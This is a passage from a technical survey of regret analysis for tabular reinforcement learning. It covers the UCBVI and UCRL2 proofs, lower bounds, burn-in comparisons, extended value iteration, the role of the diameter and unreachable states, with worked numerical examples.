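$$b_n+\sum_{s'}(\hat p-p)V^*_{n-1}+\sum_{s'}(\hat p-p)\big(\tilde V_{n-1}-V^*_{n-1}\big)+\sum_{s'}p\,\big(\tilde V_{n-1}-V^{\pi}_{n-1}\big).$$

The second term is at most the bonus, again by Hoeffding's inequality. The last sum is the expected overestimate one step later, so the expression is recursive.

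The third term is harder to bound because $\hat p$ and $\tilde V$ come from the same data, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. The analysis of UCRL2 bounds the whole sum $\sum(\hat p-p)\tilde V_{n-1}$ by the L1 error of $\hat p$ times the largest value, which introduces a factor of $\sqrt S$. Azar and colleagues avoid this factor in the main term by separating out the fixed function $V^*$. The remainder involves only the difference $\tilde V_{n-1}-V^*_{n-1}$, which shrinks as the learner gathers data.

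The proof bounds the remainder by applying Bernstein's inequality to each next state separately, which gives an error in $\hat p(s')$ of order $\sqrt{p(s')L/N}$. Once the expected number of transitions to $s'$, $Np(s')$, exceeds a multiple of $H^2L$, this error is at most $p(s')/H$. Common next states therefore add at most $1/H$ times the overestimate already in the recursion, and rare ones together add at most order $SH^2L/N$.

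Each step of the recursion multiplies the overestimate from the later step by at most $1+1/H$, and over $H$ steps these factors multiply to less than $e\approx2.72$. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, point out that the published regret bound omits this factor $e$. Including it changes the bound's constants but not its rate.

The recursion contains an expectation over next states, while the visit counts depend on the states the learner actually reaches. Replacing the expectation with the term for the state reached introduces an error at each step. These errors form a martingale difference sequence, meaning each has mean zero given everything before it. Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for such sequences, bounds their sum over all $T$ steps by a multiple of $H\sqrt{TL}$, regardless of the number of states.

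It remains to add up the bonuses. For each pair they add up as the radii do in a bandit. The sum of $1/\sqrt N$ over all $SA$ pairs is largest when each has $T/(SA)$ visits, and then it is at most $2\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $7HL$ gives a total of order $HL\sqrt{SAT}$. With the rare next states included, Azar and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Regret}(K)\le 20H^{3/2}L\sqrt{SAK}+250H^2S^2AL^2,$$

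where $L$ is now $\ln(5HSAT/\delta)$. The second term hardly grows with $K$, but it is quadratic in $S$. It dominates until $K$ is of order $HS^3A$, or in steps $T\ge H^2S^3A$. The theorem as published has $HS^3A$ steps, which Drago and colleagues correct.

### What the variance saves

The Hoeffding bonus allows for the next state's value to vary over the whole range from 0 to $H$ at every step, but it cannot vary that much throughout an episode. If a coin toss at the first step decides whether the rest of the episode gives the maximum reward or none, the variance is large at that step and zero afterwards. By the law of total variance, when rewards are deterministic given the state and action, the expected sum of the variances of the next state's value along an episode equals the variance of the total reward.

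The total reward lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2/4$, which is 2,500 for an episode of 100 steps. Assuming the largest possible variance at every step would give a total of 250,000.

The sum of the Bernstein bonuses, apart from lower-order terms, is proportional to

$$\sum\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{N}}\ \le\ \sqrt{\sum\mathrm{Var}}\,\cdot\sqrt{\sum\frac1N},$$

where the sums run over all the steps of all the episodes. The first factor on the right is of order $\sqrt{KH^2}$, and the second is of order $\sqrt{SA\ln T}$. Their product grows like $H\sqrt{SAK}$, which is smaller by a factor $\sqrt H$ than the leading term with the Hoeffding bonus.

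Showing that the values are still upper bounds takes more work with this bonus. Even if $\tilde V$ is above $V^*$ everywhere, its variance can be smaller, and the bonus might then be too small. The third term of the bonus compensates for the difference, provided that $\tilde V$ is already close to $V^*$. Azar and colleagues prove this closeness with the help of the cap $\tilde Q^{\text{prev}}$. Because of the cap, the values never rise from one episode to the next, so the current overestimate in a state is at most the average over past visits to that state. A preliminary regret bound limits this average. The final result is

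$$\text{Regret}(K)\le 30HL\sqrt{SAK}+2500H^2S^2AL^2+4H^{3/2}\sqrt{KL}.$$

The first term dominates, up to logarithms, if $K\ge H^2S^3A$ and $SA\ge H$. Because of its constants, the bound is useless for many more episodes than this condition suggests. In the example with three states, three actions and ten steps, regret cannot exceed $10K$, and the bound falls below $10K$ only after nearly a billion episodes.

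### Rates and lower bounds

So far the transition probabilities have been the same at every step of the episode. Many papers let them change with the step, so a visit to a state-action pair at step 3 gives no information about the same pair at step 4. The learner then has $SAH$ distributions to estimate instead of $SA$, and the best possible rate rises from $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ to $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. Papers that use $T$ for the number of steps write the first rate as $\sqrt{HSAT}$, and those that use it for the number of episodes write $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$.

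Lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on these rates for every process. Researchers had long quoted these bounds for fixed-length episodes by analogy with the average-reward bound of Jaksch and colleagues, in which the diameter $D$ takes the place of $H$. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gave complete proofs. The proofs use a hard process that works like a bandit with very many actions. The learner starts in a waiting state and decides when to leave. It then passes through a tree of states to one of many leaves, where its action leads to a good state or a bad state, normally with probability 1/2 each. The bad state gives no reward. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, but only after even a learner that left as late as possible would have arrived, so waiting doesn't reduce the total reward. Only one combination of leaving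 time, leaf and action raises the probability of reaching the good state, by a small amount $\varepsilon$.

There are on the order of $HSA$ combinations, and detecting an advantage of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries of each. This requires $K=HSA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and the learner loses about $H\varepsilon$ in each, for a total loss of $KH\varepsilon=\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. If the time of leaving doesn't matter, there are only $SA$ combinations, and the same calculation gives $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$. UCBVI with the Bernstein bonus therefore has the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, once $K$ is large enough.

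### Short runs

An algorithm's burn-in is the number of episodes it needs before its guarantee reaches the optimal rate. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares burn-ins for step-dependent transitions. The algorithms it lists include EULER, introduced in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019); MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation), introduced in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020); and UCBMQ, a form of Q-learning, which updates action values directly from experience. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and its last column is for 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps.

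| Algorithm | Term added to $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | Burn-in $K$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | $S^2AH^3$ | $S^3AH^3$ | 40 million |
| EULER | $S^{3/2}AH^3(\sqrt S+\sqrt H)$ | $S^2AH^3(\sqrt S+\sqrt H)$ | 31 million |
| UCBMQ | $SAH^4$ | $SAH^5$ | 160 million |
| MVP, original | $S^2AH^2$ | $S^3AH$ | 100,000 |
| MVP, modified | none | none | none |

The original MVP paper scales rewards so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, and its regret bound for step-independent transitions is $\sqrt{SAK}+S^2A$ up to logarithms. Multiplying by $H$ gives $\sqrt{H^2SAK}+HS^2A$ on the scale used here. Azar and colleagues had expected a more careful analysis of UCBVI to achieve this second term.

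Removing the $S^2$ altogether took a change to the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues trace the $S^2$ to the dependence between $\hat p$ and $\tilde V$, the same problem that led to the correction term in the proof for UCBVI. One way to deal with it is to require that the concentration inequality hold for every value function the algorithm could possibly compute, but there are too many of them if the estimates change after every episode. The modified MVP updates the estimate for a pair at a given step only when its visit count reaches a power of two, and it uses only the most recent half of the visits. Each estimate then changes at most $\log_2K$ times, which leaves few enough possibilities for a union bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most a constant times

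$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{SAH^3K\ln^5(SAHK/\delta)},\ HK\Big\}$$

for every $K\ge1$. The bound requires only that each episode's total reward be at most $H$, so a single step may pay all of it.

It also limits how many episodes the learner needs to find a good policy. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), MVP can return a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the example in the table with $\varepsilon=1$, that is about 400,000 episodes.

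"No burn-in" refers only to powers of $S$, $A$ and $H$, and the logarithmic factor is large here. For the same example with 100,000 episodes and $\delta=0.001$, the logarithm's fifth power is about ten million. This multiplies the bound by more than 3,000 and puts it far above the trivial limit $HK$. The result settles the best rate for short runs, but the explicit formula gives little indication of how MVP would perform in one.

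Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the limits for finite state spaces as settled in several major settings but not all. The algorithms with optimal guarantees for very small samples estimate a model of the environment. Standard versions of Q-learning, which don't estimate a model, don't match those guarantees, and it is not known whether another model-free method could do so while using less memory.

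### Do the constants matter?

Drago and colleagues changed only the constants in UCBVI's bonuses. They reduced the constant in the Hoeffding bonus from 7 to 2. In the Bernstein bonus, they reduced the constants under the first and third square roots from 8 to 4, the constant in the middle term from 14 to 7, and 100² to 84². They compared both versions of UCBVI with the modified MVP on random processes with three states, three actions and 5 or 10 steps, averaging over ten runs. To make the comparison fair, they let MVP pool its visits across steps and removed its bonus for unknown rewards.

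Both Bernstein versions of UCBVI did far better than the other algorithms. The regret of MVP and the Hoeffding version began to grow more slowly than $K$ only at a million episodes. In RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer must keep swimming against the current to reach the best reward, MVP's regret was still growing in proportion to $K$ at the end of the experiment. The smaller constants roughly halved UCBVI's regret there.

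MVP's bonus explains much of this. Its variance term has a constant of $460/9$, about 51, compared with 2.8 in the original UCBVI and 2 in the refined one. Zhang and colleagues chose this constant to make a proof work, and a version of MVP with smaller constants might do much better. The experiments were also small, with four runs on RiverSwim and at most five states, so they don't test the large state spaces where MVP's better dependence on $S$ should matter most.

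The refined constants reduced measured regret by a factor of 1.87, although the theoretical bound improved only by a factor of 5/4. This is probably because a learner stops choosing a worse action once the bonus falls below the gap between that action and the best one, and the number of visits this takes is proportional to the square of the bonus's constant. Dividing the bonus's main term by $\sqrt2$ should therefore roughly halve the regret.

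### Processes that are easier than the worst case

The minimax rate describes the hardest process of a given size, and most processes are easier. EULER's regret depends on $Q^*$, the largest variance of the next state's value at any state-action pair, but the learner does not have to know $Q^*$. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) quotes the leading term as $\sqrt{H\,Q^*SAK}$, which is zero in a deterministic process. For the machine that breaks down and needs repair, with full repairs only, a running machine is worth at most $5/3$ more than a broken one, so the variance is at most 0.7. Over episodes of 100 steps, the leading term is then about 12 times smaller than $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$.

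Zhang and colleagues prove similar results for the modified MVP. If the optimal policy's expected total reward per episode is $v^*$, the expected regret is at most of order $\sqrt{SAH^2Kv^*}$, up to logarithmic factors. For episodes of 100 steps, the bound is therefore ten times smaller when $v^*=1$ than when $v^*=100$.

A second kind of improvement concerns how regret grows with $K$. If the best policy is better than all others by a fixed margin, regret eventually grows only like $\ln K$, as in a bandit. In *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021) ask how large the factor in front of $\ln K$ must be for a given process. They consider algorithms whose expected regret grows more slowly than $K$ on every process in a class, and assume that all optimal policies visit the states with the same probabilities. Such an algorithm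 must collect enough data to rule out every alternative process that looks the same under the optimal policy but has a different best policy, and the factor is the smallest regret at which it can do so.

Their main addition is a constraint that the visits be achievable, since the learner can sample a pair only by following a policy that reaches it. One of their examples is a binary tree with a small reward $\varepsilon$ at a single leaf. With ten levels, 1,023 states and four actions, the constraint raises the bound from a value proportional to $24/\varepsilon$ to at least $4{,}092/\varepsilon$, because each episode tests only one leaf.

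An extra reward can also make the problem easier. Suppose the other half of the tree contains a larger reward $\kappa\ge2\varepsilon$. Once the learner has estimated all rewards to within $\kappa/2$, it can discard the half with the small reward without finding where $\varepsilon$ is. The lower bound then scales with $1/\kappa$ and no longer depends on $\varepsilon$.

This example shows that the gap between *policies* can matter more than the gap between actions. Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that UCBVI with the Hoeffding bonus has expected regret of at most order

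$$\frac{H^4SA}{\Gamma_{\min}}\ln(SAHK),$$

where $\Gamma_{\min}$ is the difference in value between the best policy and the best of the policies that are not optimal. The policy gap can also be the smaller of the two. A mistake that costs 0.1 in a state that the policy reaches once in a thousand episodes has an action gap of 0.1 but lowers the policy's value by only 0.0001. Bounds in terms of policy gaps and bounds in terms of action gaps are therefore useful for different processes. The lower bound itself is asymptotic, and in 2021 no algorithm was known to match it in general.

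More recent work combines the two kinds of improvement. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* studies logarithmic regret that also shrinks with the variance, in MDPs whose transitions change with the step. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) derives gap-dependent bounds with a separate variance for each state, and one of its analyses reduces that variance's contribution by a factor of $H$.

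## How does optimism work when the process never resets?

UCBVI's exploration bonus is proportional to $H$, the largest total reward an episode can give. Without resets, total reward has no such limit. The relevant scale is instead the span of the bias, which the learner does not know beforehand. UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, therefore searches over policies and plausible models together for the combination with the highest gain, then follows the chosen policy for a whole phase.

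### The algorithm

Let phase $k$ start at step $t_k$, and let $N_k(s,a)$ be the number of earlier visits to a state-action pair, counted as 1 if there were none. The learner computes the estimates $\hat r$ and $\hat p$ and keeps every model whose rewards $\tilde r$ and transitions $\tilde p$ satisfy, for all pairs,

$$|\tilde r-\hat r|\le\sqrt{\frac{7\ln(2SAt_k/\delta)}{2N_k}},\qquad \|\tilde p-\hat p\|_1\le\sqrt{\frac{14S\ln(2At_k/\delta)}{N_k}}.$$

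The learner looks for a policy and a model in this set whose gain $\tilde g_k$ is within $1/\sqrt{t_k}$ of the highest gain that any policy has in any plausible model. The phase ends when the learner is about to use a state-action pair that it has already visited as often during the phase as before it. (A pair that was new at the start of the phase gets one visit.) The learner updates its estimates and plans again. It needs to know $S$, $A$ and the range of the rewards, but not $D$ or the number of steps it will run for.

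A phase ends when the learner tries a new state-action pair or doubles its visits to an old one. A pair's count can double only about $\log_2T$ times in $T$ steps, so there are few phases. Jaksch and colleagues show that there are at most $SA\log_2(8T/SA)$ when $T\ge SA$. With two states and two actions, that is at most 83 phases in a million steps.

### The case for long phases

In the earlier example of two equally good rooms, a learner that kept changing its choice of room earned nothing. *Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions* (Ortner) shows that confidence intervals alone can cause this behaviour. In its example, each of two states has a loop that pays 1/2, and crossing to the other state pays nothing. Suppose the learner always heads for the loop with the higher upper confidence limit. Each use of a loop narrows its interval and lowers its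 upper limit, so after two uses the other loop has the higher limit and the learner crosses. Every third step therefore earns nothing, and the average reward is 1/3 instead of 1/2. The regret after $T$ steps is $T/6$, even though both loops are optimal and the learner's estimates are never wrong. With doubling phases, the learner still alternates but crosses only a logarithmic number of times.

A phase must not last too long either, because the chosen policy may be stuck. For example, a policy that never repairs the machine keeps it broken for the whole phase. But each of those steps is a visit to the same state-action pair, so the pair's count soon doubles and ends the phase. Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2019) use this property in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* for problems where the learner has to reach a goal state and some policies never get there.

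Late in a run, when the counts are large, the doubling rule can keep the learner on a bad policy for a long time. Suppose the learner has used half capacity on the broken machine 10,000 times and a new phase selects it again. The phase can then last for another 10,000 uses. Each use loses 1/6, so the phase loses about 1,700. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) measures regret over stretches that start when an algorithm goes back to exploring. For algorithms with the doubling rule, this local regret grows in proportion to the length of the stretch on a broad class of processes, which is the worst possible rate. Total regret can still be low because these stretches become rarer. The paper also gives a different rule for ending phases that makes the local regret sublinear and keeps the worst-case guarantee on total regret.

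### Extended value iteration

There are infinitely many plausible models, so the learner cannot plan in each one separately. Jaksch and colleagues instead define an extended process in which choosing the model is part of the action. Each extended action consists of an original action $a$, a plausible reward and a plausible next-state distribution. A policy for the extended process is therefore a policy for the original one together with a plausible model. This works because the confidence set restricts each state-action pair separately, so any combination of these choices is a model in the set.

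Planning starts from $u_0(s)=0$ and repeats

$$u_{i+1}(s)=\max_a\Big[\tilde r(s,a)+\max_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,u_i(s')\Big],$$

where $\tilde r(s,a)$ is the largest plausible reward and the inner maximum runs over all distributions within the L1 radius $d(s,a)$ of $\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)$. The learner solves the inner maximum as in the earlier three-state example, by moving a probability of up to $d(s,a)/2$ from the states with the lowest $u_i$ to the state with the highest. Sorting the states once serves all pairs, so an iteration takes on the order of $S^2A$ operations. The shift raises the expected next-state value by at most $d(s,a)/2$ times the difference between the largest and smallest $u_i$. In effect this is an exploration bonus, but one whose scale comes out of the calculation, whereas UCBVI has to take $H$ as given.

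The values $u_i$ grow forever because each iteration adds the reward of one more step, but the increase $u_{i+1}(s)-u_i(s)$ approaches the optimistic gain in every state. The algorithm stops when the largest and smallest increases differ by less than $1/\sqrt{t_k}$. No policy has a gain above the largest increase in any plausible model. The policy that attains the maxima in the last iteration has a gain of at least the smallest increase in its own optimistic model, so its gain there is within $1/\sqrt{t_k}$ of the highest gain in any plausible model. An implementation can keep the values small by subtracting the value of a reference state in every iteration, as *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (2020) does. That paper estimates the gain as the midpoint between the largest and smallest increases.

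For the machine with both repair options, if the rewards are known, the estimated transitions happen to be correct and every L1 radius is 0.1, the inner maximum shifts 0.05 of probability towards the running state. The breakdown probability then falls from 0.1 to 0.05, a full repair succeeds with probability 0.55, and a half-capacity repair succeeds with probability 0.15.

| Iteration | Increase, running | Increase, broken | Difference | Chosen action when broken |
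|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | half capacity |
| 4 | 0.939 | 0.683 | 0.256 | half capacity |
| 5 | 0.926 | 0.812 | 0.114 | full repair |
| 8 | 0.9173 | 0.9100 | 0.0073 | full repair |
| 11 | 0.9167 | 0.9162 | 0.0005 | full repair |

If the phase starts at step 1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001 and the calculation stops after iteration 11. The optimistic gain is $11/12$, or 0.9167, compared with a true optimal gain of $5/6$.

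Ordinary value iteration can fail to settle when a process is periodic. Suppose two states alternate at every step, and only the first pays a reward of 1. The values after each iteration are $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$, $(2,2)$ and so on. In each iteration one state's value increases by 1 and the other's by 0, so the difference between the increases never shrinks, even though the gain is 1/2.

Extended value iteration avoids this problem as long as every radius $d(s,a)$ is positive. In each iteration, it shifts probability towards the same best state for every pair, including the pairs that start in that state. The process therefore has a positive probability of staying in the best state, which breaks any fixed cycle. With a radius of 0.2 in the alternating example, the process stays in the first state with probability 0.1, and the difference shrinks by a tenth in each iteration. Confidence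 sets that bound each transition probability separately may not allow this self-transition. For that case, Jaksch and colleagues suggest a standard transformation that gives the process a fixed chance of staying in its current state. This doesn't change the long-run share of time spent in each state, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

### Why the diameter limits the optimistic values

The effect of an error in the transition probabilities depends on how much the values of the next states differ, so the regret proof needs a bound on the span of $u_i$. But these values come from a model that the learner chose because it was favourable, so it isn't obvious that their span is related to the true process.

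On the good event, however, the true model is in the confidence set, so the extended process contains all the true transitions among its actions. Anyone who can travel between two states in $D$ expected steps in the true process can do so in the extended process as well. The earlier argument about walking to the better state therefore applies to the optimistic values too. The walk forfeits at most $D$ units of reward on average, so no state can be worth more than $D$ less than another:

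$$\max_s u_i(s)-\min_s u_i(s)\le D.$$

The diameter appears only in this argument and never in the algorithm, which is why the learner doesn't have to know it.

The argument counts every step of the walk as a loss of one full unit of reward, even if the walk earns something. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) counts only the difference between the maximum reward and the reward earned on the way. The resulting quantity, the hitting cost, can replace $D$ in the bound for UCRL2 without any change to the algorithm. For the machine, the walk from the running to the broken state loses nothing, since every step before the breakdown earns the maximum reward of 1. The walk back loses 2, so the machine has a hitting cost of 2, compared with a diameter of 10.

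### The regret bound

Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, from any starting state and for all $T>1$,

$$\text{Regret}(T)\le34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

The proof first replaces the random rewards by their means, which adds a term of order $\sqrt{T\ln(T/\delta)}$ to the bound. In each phase where the true model is in the confidence set, the learner's options include that model paired with its best policy, so $\tilde g_k\ge g^*-1/\sqrt{t_k}$. The loss at step $t$ is therefore at most $\tilde g_k-r(s_t,a_t)$, the amount by which the learner overestimated the reward, plus the planning error $1/\sqrt{t_k}$.

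The average-reward Bellman equation splits this overestimate into parts. When value iteration stops, $\tilde g_k$ equals $\tilde r(s)+\sum\tilde p(s')u(s')-u(s)$ in every state, again up to $1/\sqrt{t_k}$. Subtracting a constant from $u$ doesn't change the equation, so the proof replaces $u$ by a centred version $w$ with values between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. The overestimate at step $t$ is then at most

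$$(\tilde r-r)+\sum_{s'}(\tilde p-p)(s')\,w(s')+\Big[\sum_{s'}p(s')\,w(s')-w(s_t)\Big]+\frac1{\sqrt{t_k}}.$$

The sum with $\tilde p-p$ is the confidence-width term, and it dominates the bound. Both distributions lie within one radius of $\hat p$, so their L1 distance is at most two radii. Multiplying by $D/2$ gives at most

$$D\sqrt{\frac{14S\ln(2AT/\delta)}{N_k(s_t,a_t)}}$$

per step. It remains to add up $1/\sqrt{N_k}$ over all steps. If the counts rose with every visit, the total would be at most about $2\sqrt{SAT}$, as in a bandit. Here they stay fixed during a phase, so later visits in the phase carry a width that is out of date. But no pair's count can more than double in a phase, and for that reason the factor rises only from 2 to $\sqrt2+1\approx2.41$. Together with the $\sqrt S$ in the radius, $\sqrt{SAT}$ becomes $S\sqrt{AT}$.

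The bracket compares the expected value of the next state with the value of the current one. Adding and subtracting $w(s_{t+1})$ turns it into

$$\Big[\sum_{s'}p(s')\,w(s')-w(s_{t+1})\Big]+\big[w(s_{t+1})-w(s_t)\big].$$

The first parts form a martingale difference sequence with terms no larger than $D$, and Azuma's inequality limits their sum to $D\sqrt{\tfrac52T\ln(8T/\delta)}$. The second parts cancel from one step to the next within a phase, leaving only the difference between $w$ at the last and first states, which is at most $D$. They don't cancel across phases, because each phase has a different $w$. Every change of policy therefore adds up to $D$ to the bound, and the total stays small only because there are so few phases.

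The remaining regret comes from phases in which the confidence set misses the true model. A phase that starts at step $t$ lasts at most about $t$ steps, so all such failures up to step $T^{1/4}$ together add at most $\sqrt T$ to the regret. After that, the failure probabilities are small enough that, with high probability, no failures occur.

For the machine with $D=10$, $S=A=2$, $\delta=0.001$ and a billion steps, the terms are as follows.

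| Source of loss | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transition widths | $2.41\,D\sqrt{14S\ln(2AT/\delta)}\,\sqrt{SAT}$ | 43.5 million |
| Reward widths and planning error | $2.41\big(\sqrt{14\ln(2SAT/\delta)}+2\big)\sqrt{SAT}$ | 3.4 million |
| Martingale term | $D\sqrt{\tfrac52T\ln(8T/\delta)}$ | 2.7 million |
| Random rewards | $\sqrt{\tfrac58T\ln(8T/\delta)}$ | 140,000 |
| Failed confidence sets | $\sqrt T$ | 32,000 |
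| Changes of policy | $DSA\log_2(8T/SA)$ | 1,200 |

The sum in the table is about 50 million. The worst policy on this machine is to always use half capacity, which would lose $1/12$ per step, or 83 million in total. The simplified formula with the constant 34 gives 160 million, and it falls below the worst policy's loss only after nearly four billion steps. Replacing the diameter with the hitting cost of 2 reduces the sum to 13 million.

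According to *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the same proof also shows that, with high probability, the total reward exceeds the benchmark $Tg^*$ by at most the same amount.

A small change to the argument gives a bound that is logarithmic in $T$. Call a phase bad if its average loss per step is more than $\varepsilon$, and let $L$ be the total number of steps in bad phases. These steps lose at least $\varepsilon L$, while the proof above, restricted to them, limits their loss to $34DS\sqrt{LA\ln(T/\delta)}$. Combining the two gives

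$$L\le\frac{34^2D^2S^2A\ln(T/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the best gain exceeds the second-best by a fixed gap, a sufficiently long phase with a suboptimal policy is bad for $\varepsilon$ equal to half the gap. Jaksch and colleagues derive an expected regret bound of order $D^2S^2A\ln T$ divided by the gap. The bound also includes a constant for short phases, which depends on how long each policy needs before its average reward settles near its gain.

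All of these bounds can greatly overstate the regret on a particular process, such as the processor queue studied by Anselmi and colleagues, which has an enormous diameter. They run UCRL2 with narrower confidence sets and advance knowledge of which transitions are possible. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{E_2AT}$, up to logarithms. Here $E_2$ depends on how often long queues occur when the processor does no work, and it stays bounded however many states the queue has. Their proof counts the visits to each state separately. The learner rarely encounters long queues, so its poor estimates there add little to the regret.

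### The lower bound

For some processes, no algorithm can avoid a substantial regret. Jaksch and colleagues show that for any algorithm, any $S,A\ge10$, any $D\ge20\log_AS$ and any $T\ge DSA$, there is a process with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$ on which the expected regret is at least

$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT}.$$

The hard process consists of about $S/2$ copies of a two-state process, in which one state gives reward 0 and the other gives reward 1. In the reward-1 state, every action leads to the reward-0 state with probability $q=4/D$. In the reward-0 state, about half of the actions lead to the reward-1 state with the same probability $q$, except that in one copy a single action does so with probability $q+\varepsilon$. The remaining actions connect the reward-0 states of all the copies in a tree, so the learner can move between copies. The condition on $D$ leaves enough time for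 these moves. The proof assumes that the learner can switch between copies instantly, which can only make the problem easier.

Without the special action, the process spends half its time in the paying state. With it, the gain is

$$\frac{q+\varepsilon}{2q+\varepsilon}\approx\frac12+\frac{\varepsilon}{4q},$$

so a learner that hasn't found the special action loses about $\varepsilon/(4q)$ per step. There are about $SA/4$ candidates. Each try succeeds with the small probability $q$, and telling $q$ from $q+\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $q/\varepsilon^2$ tries per candidate. If $\varepsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{SAq/T}$, the learner needs all $T$ steps for the search, and it loses

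$$T\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{q}\approx\sqrt{\frac{SAT}{q}}\approx\sqrt{DSAT},$$

up to a constant. The diameter enters because a success is rare but pays for about $D/4$ steps, so a tiny difference in probability has a large effect on the gain.

The upper bound for UCRL2 is larger than the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$, ignoring constants and the logarithm. With ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 20, $\sqrt{DS}$ is about 14. The constants add much more to the gap. After a million steps the lower bound is 671, while the upper bound at $\delta=0.001$ is 98 million, which is 98 times the largest possible regret.

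Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right powers of $S$ and $D$. The confidence-width term in their proof is loose for two reasons that also arise with fixed-length episodes. Using the L1 distance adds a factor of $\sqrt S$, and ignoring the variance of the next state's value adds a factor of $\sqrt D$. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* uses Bernstein confidence sets to get a leading term of order $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one state-action pair. Tossou and colleagues claim a rate of $\sqrt{DSAT}$. Other work replaces the diameter with the span of the optimal bias.

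### When some states cannot be reached

The bound is vacuous if $D$ is infinite, and the algorithm usually fails in that case. Suppose the machine's designer has listed a third state, "overdrive", that no action leads to. The learner has no data from overdrive, so its confidence set includes models in which overdrive lasts forever and gives a reward of 1 at every step. The learner also cannot rule out a transition to overdrive from the states it does visit. At step 2,000,000, with $\delta=0.001$, a state-action pair visited a million times still has an L1 radius of 0.031, and extended value iteration assigns half of that, a probability of about 1.5%, to overdrive. In the optimistic model, the learner then reaches overdrive after about 65 steps on average and receives the maximum reward from then on.

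Every policy therefore has an optimistic gain of 1, so the gain no longer separates good policies from bad ones. The ranking now depends on how quickly each policy seems to reach overdrive and how much reward it seems to give up on the way. If the learner stopped using half capacity, the radius for that action would hardly change while the others kept shrinking, until half capacity looked like the best route to overdrive. The learner therefore has to keep returning to half capacity, and the regret grows in proportion to $T$. In the proof, the widths still shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, but the time to reach overdrive in the optimistic model grows like $\sqrt N$. The span of the optimistic values grows with it, so the product of width and span never falls.

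Ignoring all unvisited states is unsafe, Fruit and colleagues explain, because the learner might then never discover states that it can reach. Their algorithm, TUCRL, rules out transitions to unvisited states only from state-action pairs with more than about $\sqrt{t_k/(SA)}$ visits. At step 1,000,000, with three states and two actions, the threshold is about 408 visits. The optimistic model still allows pairs below the threshold to lead to unvisited states. Because the threshold rises with time, the algorithm periodically reconsiders transitions it had excluded. Its regret is of order $D\sqrt{\Gamma SAT}$ up to logarithms, where $D$, $\Gamma$ and $S$ here describe only the part of the process that the learner can reach. Fruit and colleagues also prove that when a process may contain unreachable states, no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without first losing reward at a constant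 rate for a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem.

UCRL2 can have a finite regret bound even when the diameter $D$ is infinite, if the learner knows where the rewards are. Tarbouriech and colleagues consider problems in which the learner should reach a goal in as few steps as possible. They turn such a problem into one without resets by sending the learner from the goal back to the start, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Some states may be unreachable from the start, but the learner knows that they give no reward, so it has no reason to look for them. Extended value iteration therefore shifts probability towards the goal rather than towards those states. The span of the optimistic values is then at most the expected time to reach the goal from the worst state by the fastest policy, and unmodified UCRL2 has a regret bound with this time in place of $D$.

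## How low can regret go without resets?

The regret bound for UCRL2 grows like $DS\sqrt{AT}$, while no algorithm can do better than $\sqrt{DSAT}$ on the hardest processes of diameter $D$. Researchers have narrowed this gap by tightening the confidence sets, with few other changes to the algorithm, and by replacing the diameter with the span of the optimal bias. The second approach also has a smaller lower bound, of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)SAT}$ for processes with a given span, because the span is never larger than the diameter.

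### Tighter confidence sets

The L1 sets of UCRL2 include models that the data rule out. In the earlier example with estimated transitions $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and an L1 radius of 0.4, the most favourable distribution gives the third state a probability of zero, although a fifth of the visits led there. KL-UCRL, which Filippi, Cappé and Garivier introduced in 2010, measures distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead:

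$$\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\ln\frac{\hat p(s')}{\tilde p(s')}\le\frac{C}{N},$$

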